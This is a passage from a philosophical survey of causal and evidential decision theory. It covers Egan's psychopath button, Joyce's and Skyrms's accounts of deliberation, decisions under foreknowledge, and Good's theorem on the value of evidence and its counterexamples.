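| What Paul has decided | Credence that he is a psychopath | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|---|
| To press | 0.95 | −94.5 | 0 |
| Not to press | 0.01 | 8.9 | 0 |

Whichever act Paul decides on, the other looks better. Wolfgang Schwarz calls this an unstable decision problem, since the more Paul inclines towards one option, the more he should incline towards the other.

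One could try to solve the problem by banning choices that the agent knows she will regret. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, distinguishes two versions of this ban. The strong version forbids every such choice, which would leave Paul with no permissible option. The weak version forbids such a choice only if there is an alternative the agent would not regret, so it allows Paul to choose either option.

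Neither version explains why pressing seems so much worse than not pressing, but the sizes of the possible regrets may. After deciding to press, Paul would expect to be 94.5 worse off than if he had decided not to. After deciding not to press, he would think he was passing up only 8.9. The causal formula does not make this comparison, because it scores both acts using a single set of credences.

### Using all the evidence before acting

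Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, argues that Egan misapplies the theory by making agents commit before they have processed all the available information about what their acts would cause. On Joyce's view, an agent's current credences determine how she should *evaluate* her acts now. She should act on that evaluation only if her credences reflect all her available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause, and if she can use the evaluation while confident that she will do what it recommends.

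Paul's score of 4.5 fails both conditions. He has just discovered that he favors pressing but has not yet used this evidence. If he became confident that he would press, the score would fall sharply.

The gambler in the casino had a simpler decision than Paul. Her initial inclination was evidence about the payouts, and she could update on it once and then choose. Paul's inclination changes each time he re-evaluates pressing the button, so he has to keep updating.

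Brian Skyrms published a model of this process in 1990. At each stage, the agent has credences about what she will do as well as about the state of the world. She works out the value of her present situation, called the *status quo*, by averaging the causal expected utilities of her acts, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to perform each one. She then raises her credence in the acts that score above this average and lowers her credence in those that score below it. One version of the rule is

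new Cr(A) = old Cr(A) × U(A) / U(status quo)

where U is causal expected utility on a scale with only positive numbers.

Joyce applies the model to another of Egan's examples, in which someone has a chance to shoot a king. Killing him would bring about a golden age, worth 10. If she shoots and misses, the king will have her tortured, which is worth −10. Not shooting is worth 0. A brain lesion makes people more willing to shoot but makes their hands tremble. Of the people in her position, 30% have the lesion. Of those with the lesion, 70% shoot, and they always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

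At first, shooting scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4. Her credence that she will shoot is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75 conditional on shooting, and 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125 conditional on not shooting. Shooting therefore scores −5 if she decides to shoot and 7.5 if she decides not to, and neither act is ratifiable.

Adding 20 to every utility makes them all positive, so that Skyrms's rule can be applied. Shooting then scores 24, not shooting scores 20, and the status quo scores 0.28 × 24 + 0.72 × 20 = 21.12. Her credence that she will shoot rises to 0.28 × 24 / 21.12, or about 0.318. This is evidence that she has the lesion, so her credence that she has it also rises, from 0.3 to about 0.324. On the original scale, shooting now scores about 3.5 instead of 4. Further rounds lower this score until her credence that she has the lesion reaches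 0.5 and both acts score 0. She then has no reason to lean further toward either act, and her credence that she will shoot is 0.6.

This calculation keeps fixed how likely she is to have the lesion given each act. Joyce calls this *free* updating and thinks it suits an agent who believes her choice is not constrained by the lesion. Someone who regards her choice as partly an effect of the lesion would instead keep fixed that 70% of people with the lesion shoot and 10% of people without it do. Her deliberation also ends with a credence of 0.5 in the lesion, but her credence that she will shoot is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. Joyce leans towards this *constrained* version but says he has no principled argument against free updating.

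Paul's deliberation should similarly end with a credence of 1/11 that he is a psychopath. Both of his acts then score 0, and Joyce thinks Paul may rationally do either. Joyce compares this to picking between equally good options, where the agent may feel more drawn to one act without judging it better.

This answers the charge that causal decision theory tells Paul to press, but it does not show that he shouldn't press, which Egan reports is what nearly everyone judges. Paul's evidence may also keep changing. If he chooses to press and notices his hand moving towards the button, he has a new reason to think he is a psychopath. By Joyce's own standard, he should take this into account if he still has time to stop.

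### Mixed decisions and other replies

In 2008, Frank Arntzenius defended a form of causal decision theory by allowing *mixed decisions*, in which deliberation ends with the agent's credence divided among several acts. For the would-be assassin, the rational decision could be to end with a credence of 0.6 that she will shoot, as in Skyrms's model. Joyce is more willing to say that once the assassin is in this state, she may either shoot or not.

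Arntzenius also connected the ban on regret with a principle about changes in desire. If an agent's evaluation of an act will change only because she learns something, her present evaluation should equal the credence-weighted average of her possible later evaluations. The assassin's initial score of 4 for shooting passes this test. Her credence is 0.28 that she will come to value shooting at −5 and 0.72 that she will come to value it at 7.5, and 0.28 × (−5) + 0.72 × 7.5 = 4. But the average does not show that shooting will look good to her only if she has decided against it.

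A mixed decision is different from tossing a coin to decide. Suppose she resolves to shoot if a fair coin, independent of the lesion, lands heads. Choosing to toss it gives her no evidence about the lesion, so her credence stays at 0.3 and shooting still scores 4. Tossing the coin scores only 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2. Joyce concludes that randomizing does not give her a ratifiable option.

Others have questioned whether Egan's examples threaten causal decision theory. Bales (2020) argues that the objection fails given Michael Bratman's account of intentions and a certain view of which options decision theory evaluates. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases don't either. This would do little to reassure a causal theorist, since Ahmed is an evidential decision theorist. Egan's cases do seem to challenge people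 who aren't persuaded by Newcomb's problem, since Egan himself accepted the causal theorist's verdict on smoking and still thought that Paul shouldn't press the button.

### Whether a deliberating agent can predict her own choice

Skyrms's model requires Paul to have credences about what he will do while he is still deciding. Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", so an agent has no credences about the acts she is choosing between. He rejected both Jeffrey's evidential theory and Joyce's causal theory because they allow such credences.

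According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce replied in 2002 that causal decision theory does not need credences in acts, but that a deliberating agent may have them anyway. Only the evidential formula needs them, because it conditions on the act.

One reason to doubt that such credences exist is that they are hard to measure with bets. If someone would take either side of a bet in which one party stakes $3 on an event and the other stakes $1 against it, the usual method assigns her a credence of 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. But if the event is her going for a walk this evening, the bet gives her a new reason to go or to stay in. The encyclopedia compares this to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it is measuring. This is a problem for measuring the credence with bets, but it does not show that the credence doesn't exist.

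In 2007 Joyce added that an agent who regards herself as free need not base her beliefs about what she will do on the earlier evidence. Someone who has ordered coffee every day for a year can be confident that she will have tea today if she has just decided to, because her decision is new evidence that can outweigh her record.

Joyce's point that the causal formula contains no credences in acts does not fully answer Levi here, because Paul needs to take his own leaning into account. But he can do this without predicting his choice, because his leaning towards pressing is a fact about his present state of mind, and he can conditionalize on it as the gambler did. Levi's objection is therefore stronger against Skyrms's model, and against Joyce's requirement that agents be confident of doing what they recommend to themselves, than against the basic idea that Paul should use his evidence before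 acting.

### Why foreknowledge seemed to be a harder problem

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defines *foreknowledge* as knowledge about future events that those events cause. Most knowledge of the future is not like this. For example, Gallow knows it will snow in Toronto next winter, but next winter's snow did not cause his belief. Foreknowledge would require an oracle who perceives future events roughly as other people remember past ones. Even someone who thinks this is impossible can ask what it would be rational to do if one took an oracle seriously.

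Lewis described such decisions as "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", and his views on chance suggest why. For Newcomb's problem, causal theorists have a clear policy of not ranking acts by what choosing them would indicate. But an oracle who has seen how a chance event turns out gives evidence about something that a dependency hypothesis leaves open.

Lewis thought that credence should normally follow known chances, but he made an exception for evidence he called *inadmissible*, such as a vision in a reliable crystal ball. Someone who knows that a coin is fair but has seen it land tails in the crystal ball may be confident of tails.

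Price argues that this exception conflicts with Lewis's causal decision theory. Suppose an agent is offered a bet on a fair coin that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Weighted by the chances, the bet is worth 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × (−$20) = −$5. A trusted oracle tells her that she will win if she bets. On Lewis's view of evidence, she should then be nearly certain of winning, given that she bets. If she uses that credence, the bet is worth almost $10 and she should take it. But she is then weighting outcomes by their probability conditional on her act, as evidential decision theorists do.

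Price regards Newcomb problems as special cases of inadmissible evidence, in which the information is conditional on what the agent does. Price thinks that if Lewis would follow the oracle over the known chances, he should not be so quick to dismiss the evidential reasoning for taking one box. Price's solution builds on Ned Hall's proposal to treat all evidence as admissible. On Hall's view, if reliable crystal balls existed, the chances would be strange, and credence could still follow chance. Price extends this idea to causation and treats Newcomb's problem as a case of strange causation.

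### Holding fixed what the act does not influence

Gallow thinks that foreknowledge creates no new problem for causal decision theory. He traces some of the apparent problems to mistaken accounts of what would happen if the agent acted. In one of his cases, a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. Before the agent decides, an oracle tells her that the coin will land tails. If she values the bet using only the coin's chances, it is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × (−$50) = $25 whatever the oracle told her, so she would take a bet that she knows she will lose.

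Jack Spencer avoids this result by denying that the coin still has a 50% chance of landing heads once she has foreknowledge. Gallow thinks the chance is still 50% but that she shouldn't use it to evaluate the bet. He relies on an observation by Sidney Morgenbesser. Suppose you refuse a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. It seems certain, not 50% likely, that you would have won if you had bet, because betting would not have changed how the coin landed. When an agent considers what would happen if she bet, she should therefore hold fixed the result of the toss and everything else her choice does not influence. Given the oracle's report, betting scores −50, so she should refuse.

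In another of Gallow's cases, Santa has left one present for you and one for your sister. One contains a popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of the presents, and the oracle tells you that the one you choose will contain the toy. Santa has already packed the presents, and the sticker doesn't affect who gets which. Gallow concludes that you have no reason to prefer either present for the sticker, even though it is tempting to put it on your own.

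Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a rule under which you should put the sticker on your own present. His rule differs from the causal rule in the order of two steps. Suppose that, before the oracle arrives, you think each present is equally likely to hold the toy and equally likely to get the sticker. Getting the toy is worth 1 and the coal is worth 0.

Given the report, the causal theorist considers two possibilities equally likely. Either you have the toy and will put the sticker on your own present, or your sister has the toy and you will put the sticker on hers. The causal theorist then reasons that if you were to put the sticker on your own present, it would still be as likely to contain coal as the toy, so this option scores 0.5. Putting the sticker on your sister's present also scores 0.5.

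Hitchcock first supposes that you put the sticker on your own present, which leaves the toy and the coal equally likely. He then conditionalizes on the report that the present with the sticker has the toy, so this act scores 1. The same steps give the other act a score of 0. When an agent's evidence doesn't bear on the effects of her act, the order of the steps makes no difference, so the two rules disagree only in cases of foreknowledge.

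Gallow defends the causal answer by changing who chooses. Suppose your sister has the sticker, values the toy at $100, and would have to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present. You can see inside both presents. Whether you see that she already has the toy or the coal, her $90 seems wasted. This is much like the argument for two-boxing in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box, and someone who resists that argument will probably resist this one too. According to Gallow, Price accepts that putting the sticker on your own present would *cause* Santa to have given you the toy.

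### Knowing what will happen and knowing what would happen

In the fair coin case, the agent learned from the report how the coin would land whether or not she bet. Other reports give her much less information about the outcomes of acts she does not perform. Gallow imagines an agent who must flip one of two coins. The black coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, and the white coin lands tails two-thirds of the time. She wins $90 if she flips the black coin and it lands heads, and loses $90 if it lands tails. If she flips the white coin, she neither wins nor loses anything. The oracle tells her that the coin she flips will land tails.

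The report that the coin will land tails is about whichever coin she will in fact flip, so it isn't obvious that she should flip the white one. If she will flip the black coin, it will land tails and she will lose $90. If she will flip the white coin, the report is no evidence about how the black coin would have landed, and flipping the black coin would have been worth (2/3) × $90 + (1/3) × (−$90) = $30 on average.

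| | If she is going to flip black | If she is going to flip white |
|---|---|---|
| Value of flipping black | −90 | 30 |
| Value of flipping white | 0 | 0 |

Let b be her credence that she will flip the black coin. Then

- flip black: b × (−90) + (1 − b) × 30 = 30 − 120b
- flip white: 0

The two acts tie when b, her credence that she will flip the black coin, is 1/4. She should flip the white coin if b is higher and the black coin if b is lower, so neither act is ratifiable.

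The calculation assumes that if she is going to flip the black coin, what *would* happen if she flipped it is what *will* happen. This principle, called *strong centering*, allows the report to affect the score. Without it, she would use the two-thirds chance of heads in both columns, and flipping the black coin would score 30 whatever the oracle told her.

The agent knows that the coin she flips will land tails, but not that it would land tails whichever coin she flipped. To rank her acts, she needs to know what would happen under each of them, and the oracle's report helps only so far as it is evidence about that.

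Gallow's next case has the opposite kind of instability. A prince is sending a pauper into battle. She has a 10% chance of surviving without armor and a 90% chance with it, but armor would cost her life savings. The oracle tells her that she will survive. Surviving with her savings is worth 11 to her, surviving without them 10, dying with them 1 and dying without them 0. Let b be her credence that she will buy the armor.

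If she is going to buy it, buying is worth 10, because she will survive, and not buying would have been worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If she is not going to buy it, not buying is worth 11, and buying would have been worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

- buy: 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b
- don't buy: 2b + 11(1 − b) = 11 − 9b

Buying is better than not buying if b is above 1/5, and worse if b is below 1/5. Both acts are ratifiable, so whichever she expects to do will seem right to her. If she buys the armor, it probably saves her life, and if she doesn't, she survives anyway and keeps her savings. She would have good reason not to buy the armor if she knew she would survive either way, but the oracle has not told her that.

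Similar instability arises without an oracle. In an example from Gibbard and Harper, Death has reliably predicted whether a traveler will choose Aleppo or Damascus, and is waiting in that city. As soon as she settles on one city, she should think she would be safer in the other. Gallow therefore treats instability as an old problem for causal decision theory that foreknowledge doesn't create. He has explored revisions to the theory elsewhere, because he doesn't believe an act can stop being permissible merely because someone is about to do it. But he thinks the theory correctly identifies which act would turn out better in each possibility.

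His distinction also applies to Egan's example of an infallible oracle who predicts that you will be bitten by a rabid dog. Egan thinks you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, not poison the neighbors' dogs in the hope of avoiding the bite. Vaccination makes sense because it would make the bite less harmful. Poisoning the dogs is harder to assess, because you know you will be bitten anyway if you are going to do it, but it might have prevented the bite if you are not. Egan thinks any attempt to escape the prediction is doomed. He is right about any attempt you actually make, but it doesn't follow that one you never make would have failed.

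### When the right choice would undermine the report

The oracle might also predict the choice itself. Suppose an agent can have either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells her that she will take the $1. Gallow thinks she should still take the $100. The report has not changed what either option would give her. She may learn from it that she will choose badly, but only if she does choose badly. If she took the $100, either the oracle would have told her something different or the report would have been false.

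He compares this with someone who knows that he will stay in bed and miss an important meeting. That person can't justify staying in bed by saying he already knows he will miss the meeting, because he would not have known this if he had got up.

Gallow and Reuben Stern disagree about how this applies to a medical example. Smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs. An agent would enjoy smoking but hate to get cancer, and the oracle tells her that her lungs will blacken. Stern thinks she might as well smoke. Gallow also assumes she is very confident that only smoking blackens lungs. If she then smokes and gets cancer, her choice will have killed her, even though the oracle foresaw the blackening. If she decides not to smoke, she should begin to doubt the report or her memory of it.

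The answer is less clear if a rare genetic condition can also blacken the lungs. Deciding not to smoke is then evidence that she has the condition, in which case smoking would do her no further harm. Deciding to smoke is evidence that she doesn't have it and that smoking would harm her. As with the two coins, neither decision is ratifiable.

Under Stern's decision rule, the agent should smoke in both versions. She forms her credences from ordinary evidence, then holds her foreknowledge fixed while she considers each act. Gallow objects that this rule gives the wrong result in a variant of the choice between $1 and $100, where the oracle tells the agent only that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she holds this fixed while considering the $1, she has to imagine taking the $1 and ending up $100 richer anyway. The rule therefore ranks the two options equally and permits her to take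 the $1, although taking it would in fact leave her only $1 richer.

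## Whether to observe before choosing

The agent didn't ask for the oracle's reports, but more often an agent can decide whether to get more evidence before she acts. Suppose that before a patient's first dose, a doctor offers her a free blood test that shows without error whether she is a responder. Her credence that she is a responder is 0.5, so taking the drug scores 45 and abstaining scores 30. If the test shows that she is a responder, she will take the drug, which is then worth 75. If it shows that she is not, she will abstain, which is worth 30.

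- choose now: 45
- take the test, then choose: 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 30 = 52.5

She should accept the test, and she should be willing to give up as much as 7.5 units of utility for it. If the test would reduce her utility by 10 units, she should take the drug without it. The test is useful, but she can choose rationally without it, and the figure of 52.5 is itself a forecast she makes before the blood test.

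The value of the test depends on her credence q that she is a responder. With the test she expects 75q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 45q. Without it she expects the higher of 15 + 60q and 30.

| Credence that she is a responder | Choose now | Test first | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 34.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 41.25 | 11.25 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 52.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 69 | 70.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

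The test is worth most at 0.25, where taking the drug and abstaining are equally good.

A less accurate test is worth less. Suppose the test is right 80% of the time for both kinds of patient, and her credence is 0.5 again. A positive result would raise her credence to 0.8, and taking the drug would score 63. A negative result would lower it to 0.2, and she would abstain and get 30. The two results are equally likely, so she would average 46.5 with the test, a gain of only 1.5. If the test were right 70% of the time, a negative result would leave her credence at 0.3. She would then take the drug whatever the result, so the test would be worth nothing. A test that is wrong 80% of the time is as useful as the first one, provided she knows its error rate and reads the results in reverse.

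### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the general result in 1967, in answer to a question from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about why we should bother to make new observations. According to Good's theorem, if an agent conditionalizes and maximizes expected utility, making a cost-free observation before choosing has at least as high an expected utility for her as choosing now. Its expected utility is higher if the observation might show that another option is better than her present choice.

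Let e range over the possible results of the observation, and let U(A | e) be the expected utility that act A would have after result e:

U(A | e) = sum over K of Cr(K | e) × u(A and K)

Her present expected utility for A is the average of these figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. So the values of her two options are

- choose now: max over A of [sum over e of Cr(e) × U(A | e)]
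- observe first: sum over e of Cr(e) × [max over A of U(A | e)]

A\* is the best act by her present credences. It is still available after each result e, so the best act after e is at least as good as A\* would be after e. The average value of these best acts, weighted by Cr(e), is therefore at least as high as the present value of A\*. In the drug example, A\* is taking the drug. Its values after the two results are 75 and 15, which average 45. The best acts after those results have values of 75 and 30, which average 52.5.

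In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government choosing among several tax regimes to maximize total income. If it can pick the best regime for each state separately, total income will be at least as high as under any single national regime.

Others saw the point before Good. Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954, and Frank Ramsey sketched one in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

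The theorem is about expected value, so an observation can still leave the agent worse off. With the 80% test, there is a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance that the patient is a responder and gets a negative result. She would then decline a drug that would have been worth 75 to her and get only 30. She should still take the test if it is free, because there is a 0.4 chance that it will correctly lead her to decline a drug that wouldn't help.

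### What the proof takes for granted

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the assumptions behind the proof. One is that the agent evaluates acts as Savage did, using her unconditional credences in the states.

Another is that observing does not change the relevant states or the acts available afterwards. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When the time comes to light it, Abbott asks whether it is dry, and Costello says he is sure because he lit it a little while ago. Lighting the match showed that it was dry, but it also meant they could no longer use it.

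Knowledge can also make an outcome worse directly. In the blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel because she likes the suspense. She could first read a plot summary that reveals the villain, but then she would rather read the biography. She should not read the summary, even if it is free and takes no time.

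The proof also requires the agent to be certain that she will respond well to the evidence. Skyrms gives two examples in which she isn't. In one, a captor is about to put a worm in her brain that will make her conditionalize on the opposite of whatever she observes. In the other, she is a compulsive loser who will update correctly and then choose the worst act.

By contrast, she does not have to become certain of anything when she observes. Paul Graves extended the theorem to Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, and Skyrms drops any assumption about what form the evidence will take. He requires only that the agent now trust her future credences. If she supposes that her credence in some proposition will become 0.8, her present credence in it on that supposition should also be 0.8. Her present credence is therefore the average of the credences she might come to have. For example, the patient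 might expect a conversation with her doctor to leave her credence at either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. If she trusts the process, the conversation is worth 1.5 to her, the same as the 80% test, even if she could never put into words what she learned from the doctor's manner.

Ulysses did not trust his future credences in this way. He knew he would stop believing the rocks were dangerous after hearing the sirens, and he did not take this as a reason to think they were safe. He therefore had his crew block their ears and tie him to the mast. He was protecting himself from a change of belief that he did not regard as learning, so his case is not an exception to the theorem.

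### The result for causal decision theory

Good proved his theorem within Savage's theory, and Skyrms asks whether it carries over to causal decision theory. It carries over directly to the version that uses subjunctive conditionals, because each of Savage's states determines what every act would lead to and so can be treated as a set of conditionals of the form "if I did A, O would result".

His own version and Lewis's allow the outcome to be a matter of chance. There, u(A and K) is an average over the possible consequences C, and the proof works if observing leaves this average alone. Skyrms gives two conditions that together guarantee this:

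- u(C and A and K and e) = u(C and A and K)
- Cr(C | A and K and e) = Cr(C | A and K)

The first condition makes precise the requirement that the information be free, which the crime novel violates. The second requires that the result be relevant to an act's consequences only as evidence about K. The patient's test meets this condition because, once she knows that she is a responder, she should put her chance of recovering on the drug at 0.9 whatever the test result. Skyrms thinks the second condition will hold whenever the agent has applied the theory properly, because a dependency hypothesis should already include everything outside her influence that affects the chances.

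He also infers that agents like Paul, whose leaning towards the button was evidence that he was a psychopath, get free information by noticing their own leanings. If thinking is also free, they have a reason to use that information before they act. This supports Joyce's view that Paul should not press based on his initial credences, but it does not justify deliberating for as long as there is anything left to learn. An agent who always put off her choice to get one more piece of free information would never choose, and Good's theorem compares choosing now with choosing *later*. Skyrms concludes that one has to evaluate a whole strategy of deliberation, including the chance that it will end without a decision.

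### A free look into the opaque box

Evidential decision theory lacks this guarantee. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look into the opaque box before she chooses, and the predictor is right about 90% of the people who receive this offer, whatever they do. An evidential theorist who looks will take both boxes, because doing so gets her $1,000 more whatever she sees, so her looking is evidence that the predictor foresaw her taking both. Looking has an evidential expected value of only $101,000, the same as taking both boxes in the original problem, while refusing to look and taking only the opaque box has one of $900,000. By her rule, she should therefore refuse to look, and even pay up to $799,000 to stop someone from showing her.

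The standard formula for the value of observing would not have shown her the disadvantage of looking. Suppose she is initially convinced that she will refuse the offer and take one box, so her credence in a full box is 0.9. Weighting the payoffs after seeing a full or an empty box by her present credences gives 0.9 × 1,001,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 901,000. Schwarz uses a similar calculation to show that this formula is a shortcut and not a proper application of the theory. For an evidential theorist, the right weights are her credences on the supposition that she looks.

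A causal decision theorist has no reason to refuse to look in the opaque box before choosing. She will take both boxes whether or not she looks and whatever she sees, and looking doesn't affect what is in the opaque one. Looking and not looking are therefore worth the same to her, so her only reason to look would be curiosity.

An evidential theorist can point out that people who refuse to look are richer on average, the same kind of argument she makes in the original problem. But her position is odder here. She refuses to look because she knows that she would rightly decide to take both boxes whatever she saw, and she prefers not to be in a position to make that decision. Her refusal doesn't come from distrust of her eyes or her later reasoning.

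Nielsen's 2024 article in *Analysis* is titled *Only CDT values knowledge* (CDT is causal decision theory). Without restrictions, that claim would be too strong, because causal decision theory also recommends against some free observations.

### When looking is itself evidence

Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, showed how this can happen. An act is *symptomatic* if it is evidence for a state that it does not tend to cause, and observing can itself be symptomatic.

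In one of his cases, which later writers have simplified, a psychologist called Professor Finkelstein has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. The agent may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up. Winning is worth 1 to her, losing −2, and declining the bet 0. Before deciding, she may look into the white box. Finkelstein has already predicted whether she will look. He left the black box's coin heads up if he predicted that she would, and tails up otherwise.

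Suppose he is right 90% of the time whether or not she looks, she thinks she is equally likely to look or not, and the coin in the white box gives her no evidence about the other coin. Her credence in heads is 0.5, so the bet scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and she will decline it if she doesn't look. If she does look, her credence in heads will rise to 0.9 because she will have learned that she looked. The bet will then score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, and she will accept it.

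She can foresee all this, but looking would not turn the coin over. Looking would lead her to accept a bet whose expected value is −0.5 by her present credences. If she didn't look, she would decline the bet and get 0. Causal decision theory therefore recommends not looking.

The 90% figure matters because she will accept the bet only if her credence in heads is above 2/3. If Finkelstein were right just 60% of the time, looking would raise her credence to 0.6, where the bet scores −0.2. She would then decline the bet whether or not she looked, so looking would do no harm.

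An ordinary test might move her credence up or down, and the possible resulting credences average out to the one she started with. Here, she knows that looking would move her credence in only one direction. While deciding whether to look, she ignores the evidence that looking would provide, because her credences about the coin don't depend on what she might choose. But once she has looked, she will know that evidence and act on it. Maher proved that the conflict disappears if the agent can control her future choices. If she could look and commit to declining the bet, looking would also be worth 0, and the theory would permit it. More generally, he found that causal decision theory can recommend against its own later use.

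As in Newcomb's problem, people who take the advice do worse on average. Those who follow it and don't look get 0, while those who look win 90% of their bets and average 0.7. A causal theorist will reply that people who look tend to find a coin that was already heads up.

That average is an accident of the example. In a case of Schwarz's called Rain, the agent chooses between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has set up the boxes as follows:

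| | Black box | White box |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted that she would look | $1 | $0 |
| Predicted that she would not look | $0 | $2 |

She thinks the two predictions are equally likely, so by her present credences the white box is worth 0.5 × $2 = $1 and the black box is worth 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor foresaw her looking, and she will take the black box. Causal decision theory uses her present credences, so it again recommends not looking, and this time the people who don't look usually end up with more. Her reluctance has nothing to do with the weather, since she would be just as reluctant to look if she already knew that it was raining.

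Schwarz thinks such cases show that Skyrms's argument is fallacious, but it seems fairer to say that the argument needs an explicit assumption beyond his two conditions, namely that the act of observing is not evidence about the dependency hypotheses. The formula in the proof uses the same credences in those hypotheses whether or not the agent observes, which is correct when the assumption holds. It holds for the patient's blood test unless responders are more inclined to accept the test.

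### Middle Knowledge

Another of Schwarz's cases raises a different difficulty. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if the agent had no evidence favoring either, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Unknown to the psychologist, someone who saw where the money went hands the agent a note that names the box. The agent is 90% confident that the note is right.

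If she reads the note, she will take the box it names and can expect $0.90. If she doesn't read it, she will take a box without any evidence, and that box will have the dollar in it, so she can expect $1. She should leave the note unread.

In this example, reading the note is not evidence about where the money is. The problem is how Good's proof values choosing now. Suppose before she starts to choose, she thinks each box is equally likely to hold the dollar. Each box then has an expected value of $0.50, so Good's proof would set the value of choosing now at $0.50, well below $0.90. But she also knows that whichever box she takes will hold the dollar, although she can't yet tell which box that is.

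Schwarz tries to repair the proof by listing three further assumptions it would need, which are roughly as follows. The first is that each possible answer is just as likely if the agent asks for it as if she doesn't. The second is that an act is as likely to yield a given amount of utility after she learns the answer as it would be if the answer were true but unknown to her. The third is that the value of choosing now equals the value of the act she would choose. Rain violates the first assumption, the crime novel the second, and Middle Knowledge the third.

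He adds a difficulty that affects even ordinary observations. Someone who reads the plot summary learns who the villain is and also that she *knows* who the villain is, and only the second fact spoils the novel. A full description of what she learns by looking always includes the fact that she looked. The results e in the proof are supposed to cover all the possibilities, but these descriptions don't, because none of them would be true if she had not looked. This is harmless for the blood test, because the patient's knowing the result doesn't affect how well the drug works.

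### Judging an observation on the supposition that one makes it

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, proposes changing causal decision theory so that it would never forbid a cost-free observation, even a symptomatic one. He adds the strong version of the ban on regret that Joyce distinguished, so that an agent may choose only ratifiable acts.

The 90% version of the Finkelstein case shows how the rule works. The agent will accept the bet if she looks and decline it if she doesn't.

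| What she has decided | Credence in heads | Look | Don't look |
|---|---|---|---|
| To look | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Not to look | 0.1 | −1.7 | 0 |

If she supposes that she has decided to look, looking is best, so it is ratifiable. Not looking is also ratifiable, and the rule permits either.

Looking is always ratifiable for much the same reason that Good's theorem is true. On the supposition that she has decided to look, the agent's credences are the average of those she might have after looking, so Good's proof still works with these credences in place of her original ones. Choosing the best act for each thing she might see is at least as good as performing the one act she would have chosen without looking.

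The result depends on several assumptions. The agent must trust her future credences, as Skyrms required. She must know afterwards whether she looked, and looking must not change the value of her later acts. She must foresee that she will choose whatever is best by her later credences. Her later acts must not be evidence about the states. This last assumption excludes Newcomb's problem and Middle Knowledge, because in each case her choice of box is evidence of where the money is.

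Dziurosz-Serafinowicz also assumes that looking is evidence about the states and that not looking is no evidence about them. Both cannot be true for an agent who gives some credence to each option. Her present credence in heads must be the average of her credence given that she looks and her credence given that she does not, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to look. If one of these is higher than her present credence, the other must be lower. The main result does not need this assumption, because the argument above works whatever act she would have performed without looking.

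The assumption does affect his example in which looking is the *only* ratifiable option. In it, Finkelstein is right 60% of the time and the white box is informative. After looking, the agent's credence that the hidden coin is heads up will be 0.8 if the coin she sees shows heads and 0.4 if it shows tails, and the two results are equally likely. She will bet only if she sees heads, so looking is worth 2/3 to her if the hidden coin is heads up and −1/2 if it is tails up. If deciding not to look left her credence in heads at 0.5, looking would score 0.083 and not looking would score 0, so not looking would not be ratifiable. But he also gives her an even chance of looking, so her credence in heads if she doesn't look must be 0.4. Looking then scores 0.4 × 2/3 − 0.6 × 1/2 = −0.033, and not looking is ratifiable.

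His general point still holds with other numbers. If the visible coin always matched the hidden one, she would bet exactly when she was going to win. Supposing she had decided not to look, looking would score 0.4, so not looking would not be ratifiable.

Adopting the rule just to protect free observation would be expensive. Besides leaving Paul with no permissible option, it can lead to poor choices, as an example of Skyrms's shows. An agent may choose one of three shells, and a very good predictor has put money under them:

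| | Shell 1 | Shell 2 | Shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Predicted shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $100 |
| Predicted shell 3 | $0 | $200 | $20 |

Only shell 1 is ratifiable, since someone who has settled on shell 2 should expect more from shell 3, and someone who has settled on shell 3 should expect more from shell 2. An agent who followed the rule of choosing only ratifiable options would almost certainly get ten cents, while one who picked shell 2 or shell 3 would probably get at least $10.

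### Two defenses of refusing to look

Ahmed and Salow also argue that refusing free evidence can be rational. Their cases don't involve predictors or symptomatic acts. They accept that Good's proof is valid but think two of its premises are open to doubt.

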